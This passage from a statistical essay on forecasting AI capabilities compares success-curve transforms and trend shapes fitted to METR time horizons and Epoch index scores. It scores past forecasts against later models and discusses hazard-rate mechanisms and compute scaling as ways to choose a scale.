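Idahosa-Taylor recounts an early attempt at a solution, in which Mantel and Bryan chose one curve and used it cautiously. They proposed extending a probit line down to a "virtually safe dose". Observed slopes were generally steeper than 1 probit for each tenfold change in dose, so they fixed the slope at 1, which makes the estimated risk fall more slowly as the dose shrinks. In the example, this lowers the one-in-a-million dose from 1/510 to about 1/3,000. That is still about 65 times the dose the logistic curve allows, so the cautious slope made up for only a small part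 of the difference between the two curves.

In 1986, EPA chose a default curve and stopped presenting the result as a best estimate. Its formula for the probability of cancer at dose d was

P(d) = 1 − exp(−(λ₀ + λ₁d + λ₂d² + …))

where none of the λs can be negative. At very low doses the terms in d² and above become negligible, so the extra risk is roughly proportional to the dose. The agency used an upper confidence limit, and it described the answer as a plausible upper limit on a risk that might be as low as zero. It had a partial reason from biology for a straight line at low doses: a chemical that speeds up a process already causing cancer should add risk almost in proportion to the dose.

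Crump (1984) had meanwhile proposed reporting the benchmark dose, which barely depends on which curve is fitted. It is a lower confidence limit on the dose that raises the response by a set amount, such as 1% or 10%, so the calculation never goes far below the observed range. EPA's 2005 guidelines build on a similar idea. Analysts fit a curve only as far as a "point of departure" near the lowest observed responses. They then extrapolate from there in a separate step, using a straight or curved line depending on what they know about how the chemical causes cancer.

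British agencies preferred to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which requires no extrapolation but gives no way to rank risks. More recently they have considered the margin of exposure, which is the ratio of the dose that harms animals to the dose people receive, and they treat a ratio above 10,000 as low concern. Idahosa-Taylor notes that even this ratio depends on an implicit assumption about the curve, because how much a larger margin matters depends on how steeply the risk falls.

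Capability forecasters could copy the two-step method fairly directly. In the benchmark example, the date for 60% corresponds to the point of departure, and everything after that needs its own justification. The cautious default is harder to copy because which date is cautious depends on the decision. The cautious date for 99% is year 2.0 for a developer preparing defences against a dangerous ability, but year 4.5 or later for a hospital waiting for a tool reliable enough to use. Picking the safest curve is a way to make decisions and gives no reason to believe the date.

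### Changing the trend shape instead

So far every trend has been straight on its own scale. A forecaster who has settled on the logit scale may still doubt that progress will stay steady. One simple way to bend the trend is to make each year's step a fixed multiple of the step before. The two known scores don't determine that multiple. If it is two-thirds, the later steps add up to only twice the first one, so the pass rate never gets above 98.8% and never reaches 99%.

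Smaller bends in the trend also change the forecast. The table shows the year the pass rate reaches 99% on each scale if the yearly steps shrink by 20%, stay equal or grow by 20%.

| Scale | Steps shrink by 20% | Equal steps | Steps grow by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Probit | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Logit | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Gompertz | 10.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The bend in the trend hardly affects the forecast on the complementary log-log scale, where the target is about one yearly step away, but affects it greatly on the Gompertz scale, where the target is three and a half steps away. The choices of transform and trend shape overlap, because a straight line on the Gompertz scale slows down when redrawn on the logit scale, with yearly steps of 2.20, 1.46 and 1.27. A forecaster who widens the range separately for each choice is therefore partly counting the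 same uncertainty twice.

### Four shapes for METR's data

Moss ran this kind of comparison on METR's results in February 2026. The analysis estimates the abilities of the AI models and the difficulties of the tasks together, with difficulty rising on average in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Like Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model, it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that saturates. These are the dates at which the 50% time horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals:

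| Trend shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

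The gap between the straight line and the quadratic grows from 10 months at the first threshold to 31 months at the second. Each interval is conditional on its own trend shape being right, so none includes the uncertainty about the shape. The saturating curve's forecast differs most, since it almost never reaches either threshold.

Yet the four shapes fit about equally well. Moss scored each one on how well it predicted results left out of the fit one at a time, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. Like hiding task families, leaving out single results barely tests the trend, because an AI model's ability can still be estimated from its other results. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, but fitting it to the data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the starting assumptions.

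METR staff replied that Moss had used only the newer part of the data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. They expected most of the rival shapes to fit the early trend badly, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. The objection was reasonable, because a longer record should make a wrong shape easier to detect. But when Moss refitted everything with the older AI models included, the scores differed by at most about 3 points. The older models put a kink in the record shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve fits that record well.

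So the longer record did not support the straight line. It suggests that all four shapes are wrong about the period as a whole, but it does not show that they are equally good. Moss did not fit a line with a break, and prefers to forecast from the newer data alone. That is defensible if the kink marks a lasting change, but it leaves out most of the evidence that METR's staff wanted to use.

The definition of an 80% horizon affects the horizons a lot and the forecast dates much less. The horizon can describe a task of average difficulty for its length, or a task picked at random from those of that length. Random picks include some very hard tasks, which lower the success rate. For one recent AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon was around 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR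 also used the second definition and got horizons about twice METR's. The two analyses probably differ because they handled tasks whose human times are only estimates in different ways.

At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of 22 amounts to only about 19 months of progress. On the straight line, the 125-year date moves by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. As in Kwa and colleagues' forecast, an error in the level of every horizon only delays the forecast date by a fixed amount.

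### One number for the bend

Moss connects the 125-year horizon with AI Futures, a forecasting project that treats it as the threshold at which an AI system can automate coding. In the project's forecast, a single parameter controls how much the trend curves.

Let each doubling of the time horizon take r times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

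D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

months, or simply nD when r = 1. A horizon of 125 years is 1,500 times a horizon of one month, which is about 10.6 doublings. Starting from the one-month horizon with D = 4.3 months:

| r | Months from a one-month to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75 |
| 1.05 | 58 |
| 1.00 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.85 | 24 |

Changing r from 1.05 to 0.95 brings the forecast date forward by almost two years. At r = 0.90, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months, before the exponential trend reaches a horizon of 125 years.

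Past data can do little to narrow this range. With r = 0.95, the doubling time falls from 4.3 months to 4.1 after one doubling, a change much smaller than the width of Moss's 95% interval for the average doubling time (3.7 to 5.1 months). The "slight" bend that METR's staff had in mind could therefore be too small to detect in past data and still change the year in which a threshold is reached.

### What agreement across scales can establish

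When forecasts on several scales give nearly the same date, the date does not depend much on which of those scales is right. The forecasts for the 60% target in the benchmark example agree in this way.

Even if the forecasts agree, the date may be wrong, because they all start from the same scores and share any mistake in them. If the year-1 pass rate should have been 45% because some answers had leaked into the training data, the dates for 99% become 2.2, 3.1, 3.4 and 5.1, each between two and seven months later than before. The forecasts also all assume that the trend continues. If developers run short of computing power or training data in year 2, all four will be wrong.

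Whether the forecast looks robust also depends on which scales the forecaster compares. The logit and probit scales are so similar that their forecasts were almost certain to agree, and straight lines on them reach 99% in years 3.1 and 2.8. Someone who tries only those two can report that the forecast is robust to the choice of transform. Adding the Cauchy curve, which the *Linear Model* textbook includes and which Barry tried on METR's data, shows that the forecast is sensitive to that choice. The Cauchy transform is tan(π(p − 1/2)), and a straight line on that scale doesn't reach 99% until year 11.3.

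Evidence can sometimes narrow the list of transforms. The Cauchy line is at 18% in year 0.5, well below the other four, so a benchmark with about 170 tasks could count against it. But no benchmark can narrow the list enough by testing only the range between 10% and 50%. Scores in that range don't constrain the transform above the highest known score, so a forecast can be robust only to a chosen set of scales.

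EPA's guidelines raise a related objection, that a long list of curves presented without enough context to judge between them mostly reflects which computer programs are available and gives little information about cancer. The same objection applies to trend shapes. Moss calls the quadratic a somewhat arbitrary choice and gives no particular reason for including the saturating curve. The forecasts would have looked more like a consensus for around 2030 if the table had included another accelerating shape, and more evenly split if it had included another that levels off.

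Averaging has the same weakness. The mean of the three 125-year dates is around the end of 2030, but it leaves out the saturating curve, which never reaches that level. A median could include that curve by counting "never" as a result. Either way, the weights reflect the forecaster's opinion of the shapes, since the fits give almost no reason to prefer any of them.

The check is most useful when the scales on the list differ over the stretch between the last score and the target. For a target of 99%, that means including at least one scale that compresses high pass rates, such as the complementary log-log, and one that spreads them out, such as the Gompertz. If those two gave nearly the same date, the choice of transform would matter little. If the dates are years apart, as they are here, the forecaster should report the whole range, unless something other than the fit gives a reason to drop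 one of the scales.

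## Whether the lines predicted later AI models

New AI models can settle some of the disagreements that past data leave open, and predicting their results is a harder test than predicting results on hidden tasks. A future model has no other results, so the forecast has to take its ability from the trend line and use the transform to convert that ability into a pass rate. An error in either the trend's shape or the transform can make the forecast wrong. Later models also tend to score above the fitted range, where alternative transforms differ most.

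### Scoring rival scales on the same outcomes

Rival scales should be compared by their errors in predicting how many tasks the next AI model will solve, since every forecaster predicts that number. Errors measured in each scale's own units cannot be compared. For example, a miss of 0.4 on the logit scale is neither larger nor smaller than a miss of 0.3 on the Gompertz scale.

Take the invented benchmark that rose from 10% to 50% in a year. Suppose the best AI model at year 2 solves 178 of 200 independent tasks, or 89%. The log-likelihood of that result under a forecast pass rate p is

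178 ln p + 22 ln(1 − p)

| Straight line on | Forecast for year 2 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Logit scale | 90% | −69.4 |
| Gompertz scale | 81% | −74.0 |
| Complementary log-log scale | 99% | −103.1 |

The logit forecast gave the result about 100 times the probability that the Gompertz forecast did, a difference of 4.6 in log-likelihood. The complementary log-log forecast did worst, predicting two failures when there were 22.

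Even so, the result doesn't show that the logit is the right transform. A forecaster using the Gompertz scale would have predicted exactly 89% if they had expected the second year's step to be 49% longer than the first. The result is evidence against a straight line on the Gompertz scale, but not against a curved one.

Forecasts of time horizons also need an agreed unit of error. Suppose one forecaster predicts 4 hours, another predicts 18, and the measured horizon is 10. The first forecast is closer in hours (6 off against 8), but the second is closer on a logarithmic scale (0.85 doublings off against 1.32). The unit also affects what a forecaster should predict. Someone who thinks 5 hours and 45 hours equally likely should predict 25 hours to minimise the expected squared error in hours, but 15 hours to minimise it in log hours.

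### A ceiling of about three hours

This problem lies behind the most specific prediction that METR's line would bend. In the February 2026 preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting AI models:

horizon = γσ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic curve and γ is the ceiling. The fitted curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so according to this fit, growth had been slowing for eight months.

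When errors are measured in minutes, early AI models barely affect the fit. Predicting a full minute for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, adds less than 1 to the total of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188. METR fitted its line to logarithms, where the GPT-2 error is about five doublings and the GPT-5 error is about a seventh of one. The sigmoid was chosen to minimise errors in minutes, so it had an advantage over METR's line on that measure. It also had three adjustable numbers to the line's two, and both curves were judged on the data used to fit them. The three researchers accept that the comparison isn't fair, and offer the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a proven one.

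Still, the fit implies a ceiling that we can check against later AI models. A logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so the ceiling is twice the curve's height at its steepest point, 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes in early June, so the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

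METR had published a higher figure before the preprint's date. It added Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours, in December 2025, while the latest of the 15 AI models in the fit is from November. That estimate's margin of error was too wide to settle the matter, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 settled it. Its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end of that interval and the lowest of Barry's estimates with other success curves, nearly seven hours, are both well above the ceiling. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.

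METR's original line, which doubles every 207 days, was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, it would have reached only 4.2 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, below the measured interval. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated a faster doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, which gives 5.8 hours, just inside the interval. An exponential therefore still fit, but only with a steeper slope, which makes it a new forecast.

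The failed ceiling doesn't rule out a higher one. The same preprint's second statistical model multiplies a sigmoid for basic abilities by a term containing a second sigmoid for reasoning. The reasoning curve is steepest in June 2026, and the model's projection stays close to METR's line until July 2026, so results from the first half of that year couldn't distinguish the projection from the line.

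On METR's old task set, a time-horizon curve that levels off at 20 hours would look much like one that keeps doubling, because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. An AI model with a 50% chance of solving each of those five would solve at least four of them 19% of the time. METR therefore gives no precise horizons above 16 hours.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. That makes a plateau in mid-2026 less likely for work a computer can check. But AI models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

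### Other forecasts with dates on them

Forecasters have predicted both too much progress and too little. ryan_greenblatt's post from August 2025 describes arguments for very fast progress that could have put the horizon at 8 hours by then. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. A commenter on tdo's post noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

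Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the same benchmark was closer. They predicted that the best setups would score 87% in January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high. Faulty tasks may be one reason, since they can keep scores below 100% and would therefore bend any line that assumes a maximum of 100%.

Forecasts that missed in 2026 were mostly too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for the recent speed-up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6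 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. By March, Cotra expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure one that long.

That condition shows how a dated forecast can go unresolved. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was already above Cotra's 20th percentile in the spring, but the task set couldn't show whether any AI model had passed 24 hours. Checking a forecast of an outcome near the limit of today's tests depends on someone building better ones in time.

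The miss was even clearer for a different time horizon, which covers tasks that AI models do without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released later in 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even its lower end is above the forecast for 2028.

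The growth rate is safer to score than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. It could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but that bias remains untested.

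### The index against its own line

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives clearer evidence because Epoch keeps adding benchmarks that can still distinguish between the best AI models. The index's straight-line trend failed one test and passed another.

The backtest that failed starts in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, and its forecast was too low. The size of the gap can be measured from Epoch AI's dated scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130 points. In Ho and colleagues' fit with one break, ability before the break rose by 0.352 units a year, or about 8.4 points. At that rate, the record would have been between 146 and 147 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, about 16 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at the newer rate of 14 points a year.

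The line predicted much more accurately when it started from a later date. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast that ability would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. The same line gives a score of about 161 points for June 2026, within two points of Claude Fable 5's score. The forecast came before that result, so nobody could have adjusted the slope to fit it.

The table compares a straight line with a quadratic. Both were fitted to the six record Epoch scores of reasoning models from September 2024 to August 2025, then extended.

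| AI model | Release | Straight line | Quadratic | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 151.8 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 152.5 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 152.5 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 167.9 | 150.8 | 174 |

The quadratic fits the original six scores slightly better because it has an extra adjustable number, but it then turns downwards. Across all seven records between October 2025 and June 2026, the straight line missed by about 1 point on average, which is less than a month of progress. This is not a fully independent test, because Epoch refits every score as results arrive and the 2025 scores therefore already reflect some 2026 data, but the refitting could hardly have hidden a miss as large as the quadratic's 10 points.

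The last row of the table departs from the pattern of the earlier rows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The score is 6 points above the table's line and 7 to 8 above Ho and colleagues' line, or roughly five to seven months of progress. Refitting explains little of this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for instance, differs by only one point between Epoch's dated scores (161) and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (162). One high score can't show whether the line has become steeper or only jumped.

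A correct forecast of the index is also no guarantee for quantities derived from it. Ho and colleagues matched ability C to METR's horizons with the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

which had an R-squared of 0.85. A score of 174 corresponds to a C of about 3.66, so the formula gives roughly 125 hours, more than four times the length of the longest task in the METR data behind it.

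Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared conversions of this kind with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's (about five doublings) and 41 times Google's. The gap may only mean that messy internal work is harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, which would lower the whole trend without changing its slope. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which is harder to reconcile with the line. Four months is a short period, but a fixed difference between kinds of work can't explain a slower growth rate.

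### Forecasts from small AI models to large ones

The best-known forecast with a transform fixed beforehand used training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers recorded a prediction for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They assumed that

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, and estimated α and k from AI models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how they left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group they show and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The formula also needs small AI models that solve each problem at least occasionally, so it offered no forecast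 for the problems where a new ability would have been most surprising.

David Owen tested extrapolation more broadly in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), using results that already existed. He fitted sigmoid curves to the scores of AI models trained with less compute, then used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times more. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, which helps explain why the broad index has been easier to forecast than any one skill.

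In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied about 100 public AI models instead of training new ones. They summarised the models' standard benchmark scores as a few measures of ability, then used a sigmoid to relate those measures to performance on harder tasks. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly, and scores on simple benchmarks predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, working through tasks in several steps.

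Successes like these may not be typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that scores followed a predictable trend on only 39% of tasks. On the rest, scores were noisy, fell, changed direction, jumped or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless experimental changes, such as using different text to measure the AI models' loss, could change the pattern on the same task. The later formulas of Krajewski and colleagues and of van Adrichem and colleagues, with typical errors of 2 to 4 percentage points, show that careful extrapolation can work on chosen benchmarks. But those benchmarks weren't a random sample of the tasks a forecaster might care about, so the results aren't a reason to raise the 39% estimate.

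The 39% figure is more relevant to a safety threshold, because someone who wants to know when AI models will gain one dangerous skill can't substitute a task with a smoother curve.

### How many successes it takes

A successful forecast is evidence for a curve only to the extent that its rivals predicted something else. Suppose two forecasts differ by g points, and the measured score has independent, bell-shaped errors with standard deviation s. If the first forecast is right, each new result favours it on average by g²/(2s²) units of log-likelihood. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 then takes about

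n = 2s² ln 20/g²

results. On the index, s is about 2 points for a new AI model, judging by Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A rival like the quadratic, 10 points away, needs only one result. For a rival 1 point away the answer is 24, or several years of record-setting AI models. The real number would be higher, since AI models tested on the same benchmarks share errors.

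The accurate forecasts up to June 2026 rule out an early plateau, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the trend bends slightly, and even less about the shape of the success curve. For the invented benchmark, for example, the logit and probit lines meet at year 2, so g is zero there. The four trend shapes that Moss compared fall between these cases, because they give similar forecasts for the next few AI models but differ by years on when models will reach the thresholds people care about.

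### When the world breaks the trend

A failed forecast doesn't necessarily mean the scale caused the error. Even if every step on the scale were an equal gain in capability, the line would bend if developers found a better training method or ran short of chips.

A new training method and a stretched scale can both bend a trend line, but the bends differ in when they occur and at what scores. Suppose a leading developer is at 60 on some scale and a follower is at 40 when a new training method appears. If the method speeds up both developers, their lines bend in the same month, at different scores. If the scale is stretched above 60, the leader's line bends now and the follower's bends later, when it also reaches 60. Telling the two causes apart requires AI models that pass through the same scores at different times.

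In Epoch's analysis of the 2024 break, the record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other AI models. But the record for reasoning models starts at 136.6 and the record for other models ends at 137.6, so the two overlap by only one point. Reasoning models may really have improved faster, or the scale may be stretched above 137, as Lewis's argument about sharper benchmarks would suggest.

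A more recent and better comparison comes from six METR staff members with unusual access to Anthropic, who studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. If so, the old line failed because of a real change in how developers make AI models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

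Epoch's public scores show part of the same acceleration. Anthropic's top score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5. The industry record rose by about 18 points a year in the second period. Anthropic began that period 3 points behind GPT-5 and ended it with the record, so some of its faster gain came from catching up.

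The choice of scale can't explain why Anthropic's scores rose faster than OpenAI's. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from 150 points (GPT-5) to 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro), while Anthropic took six and a half months to go from 150.0 to 162.5. Any transform would change both companies' scores in the same way, so it couldn't make those times equal. Measurement error could account for the difference, because each score is uncertain by about 3 points, or roughly two months of progress.

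## Mechanisms and outside anchors that could single out one scale

Choosing one scale over another requires information that the scores don't contain. Accurate forecasts aren't enough, because anyone can redraw the same forecasts on a different scale. An explanation of why AI models fail would imply a success curve, and an explanation of why they improve would imply a trend shape. A forecaster could also tie ability to something outside the test that is measured in units that already mean something, such as minutes or dollars.

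### A constant risk of failure

The simplest explanation of failure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that one failure anywhere in the chain ruins the whole. An AI model then runs the same risk of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. If the rate is λ and the task takes a person t minutes, the success probability is

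p = exp(−λt)

Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln p) = ln λ + ln t

So a plot of ln(−ln p) against ln t should be a straight line with a slope of exactly 1. Changing the sign of ln(−ln p) gives the Gompertz transform, which equals the AI model's ability, −ln λ, minus the task's difficulty, ln t. If the account is right, it gives a reason to choose this transform over the other three common ones, whether or not it straightens a trend. Each halving of the hazard rate would be an equal step in ability and would double the time horizon at every success rate.

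The account also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the typical ratios in Kwa and colleagues' results were 0.17 to 0.25, all below the prediction. This is an imperfect test because those horizons come from fitted logistic curves.

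Gus Hamilton ran a more direct test by letting the slope vary. Hamilton used the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

p = exp(−(t/s)^k), so ln(−ln p) = k ln t − k ln s

Here s sets the typical length of task an AI model completes, and k is the slope. The hazard is constant if k is 1, seems to fall as the task goes on if k is below 1, and seems to rise if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard is probably not constant, mainly because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model.

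The difference matters most for very reliable performance. Here are three curves for an AI model with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Curve | Success on 4-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| METR's logistic, β = 1 | 20% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |

In the fits to METR's data, the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was a twentieth of that from the logistic curve, although the logistic fitted only slightly better. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that nobody knows which is right. Adding a second adjustable number improved the fit, but the mechanism no longer predicts the slope, which was the prediction that had made it testable.

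### How a mix of tasks disguises the mechanism

A slope below 1 may not mean that the risk falls during a task. Ord warns in a footnote to a 2025 paper that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

Suppose an AI model has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally risky, it would succeed on 0.45⁴, or 4%, of four-hour tasks. Instead it succeeds on 25%, because it fails nearly all the riskier tasks but still passes half of the safer ones. The average success curve therefore flattens out even though the risk is constant within each task.

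With the right mix, constant hazards can even produce METR's logistic curve. Let the hazard rate vary between tasks with density he^(−hλ), so that low rates are common and high ones rare. The average success rate on tasks of length t is

∫ e^(−λt) he^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

with the integral running over all positive λ. This is METR's equation with β = 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that some mix of constant hazards reproduces the logistic curve for any β up to 1, a range that covers the typical ratios between 80% and 50% horizons in METR's first paper. One mechanism therefore implies the Gompertz transform for a single task and allows the logit for a collection of tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, run into the same ambiguity from another direction. They derive both a logistic curve and a Weibull curve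 from the idea that the first fatal error ends the task, by making different assumptions about when that error arrives.

Repeated attempts at maths problems show the effect in data where researchers know the mechanism. If an AI model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially. Researchers had found that the average over a whole benchmark improves much more slowly, following a power law:

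−ln(average success rate after n attempts) ≈ an^(−b)

On the Gompertz scale, this power law is a straight line against ln n with slope b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked for its cause in 128 maths problems attempted by the Pythia family of AI models. Success on each problem improved exponentially, as expected from the formula. The power law came from a small share of problems that the models almost never solved, which dominate the average once the models have solved the rest.

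When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), so it takes 9 attempts to bring failures down to 10% and 99 to bring them down to 1%, while on a single problem with p = 0.5, nine attempts cut the chance of failure to 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears for large n if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

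The slope of that straight line therefore depends on how many of the benchmark's problems are nearly impossible for a given AI model. Removing those problems would bend the line without changing any AI model. The line shows nothing about how the AI model solves a problem, but it is still useful for prediction, and a forecaster who knows the spread of difficulty can estimate its slope from far fewer attempts.

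Repeated runs can also help separate the hazard within a task from the mix of tasks. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task of length t is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task of length 2t with the same hazard, since both require getting through 2t minutes without failing. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average over safe and risky ones. To match two runs, the single task must be more than twice as long if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

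Zhao applied this test to METR's public results and found no AI model for which the matching length was clearly more than double, so the repeated runs don't support the view that risk falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest AI models in METR's older data, the matching length was clearly less than double, even between runs METR launched at separate times, which suggests that risk rises. But in the newer data, only five of the strongest AI models had enough separate runs, and the result held for three of them. It held for none of the ten strongest when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

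All of this assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks are also harder minute for minute, the same result would appear even if risk stayed constant during each task. Zhao suggests cutting one task into versions of different lengths and running each version many times. Until someone does that, forecasters can't use the mechanism to choose a success curve.

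### Whether computing power explains the straight line

A mechanism for progress would help even if the success curve remained uncertain, because it would say when a trend should stay straight and when it should bend. The leading candidate is computing power. Suppose

ability = m ln C + b

where C is the compute used to train an AI model, m is the gain from each unit of ln C, and b stands for the quality of the training methods. If developers multiply compute by the same factor every year, ln C rises by the same amount every year. Ability then rises in a straight line, provided that b rises steadily too. The line lasts only as long as the growth in compute does.

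Ho and colleagues estimated m by comparing AI models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four AI models in each. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore raises ability by 0.28 to 0.46 units. They don't know why the newest family has the lowest slope. Its larger AI models are also the most capable of the twelve, so the scale may compress gains at that level, but four AI models per family are too few to distinguish this from chance or from something peculiar to the family.

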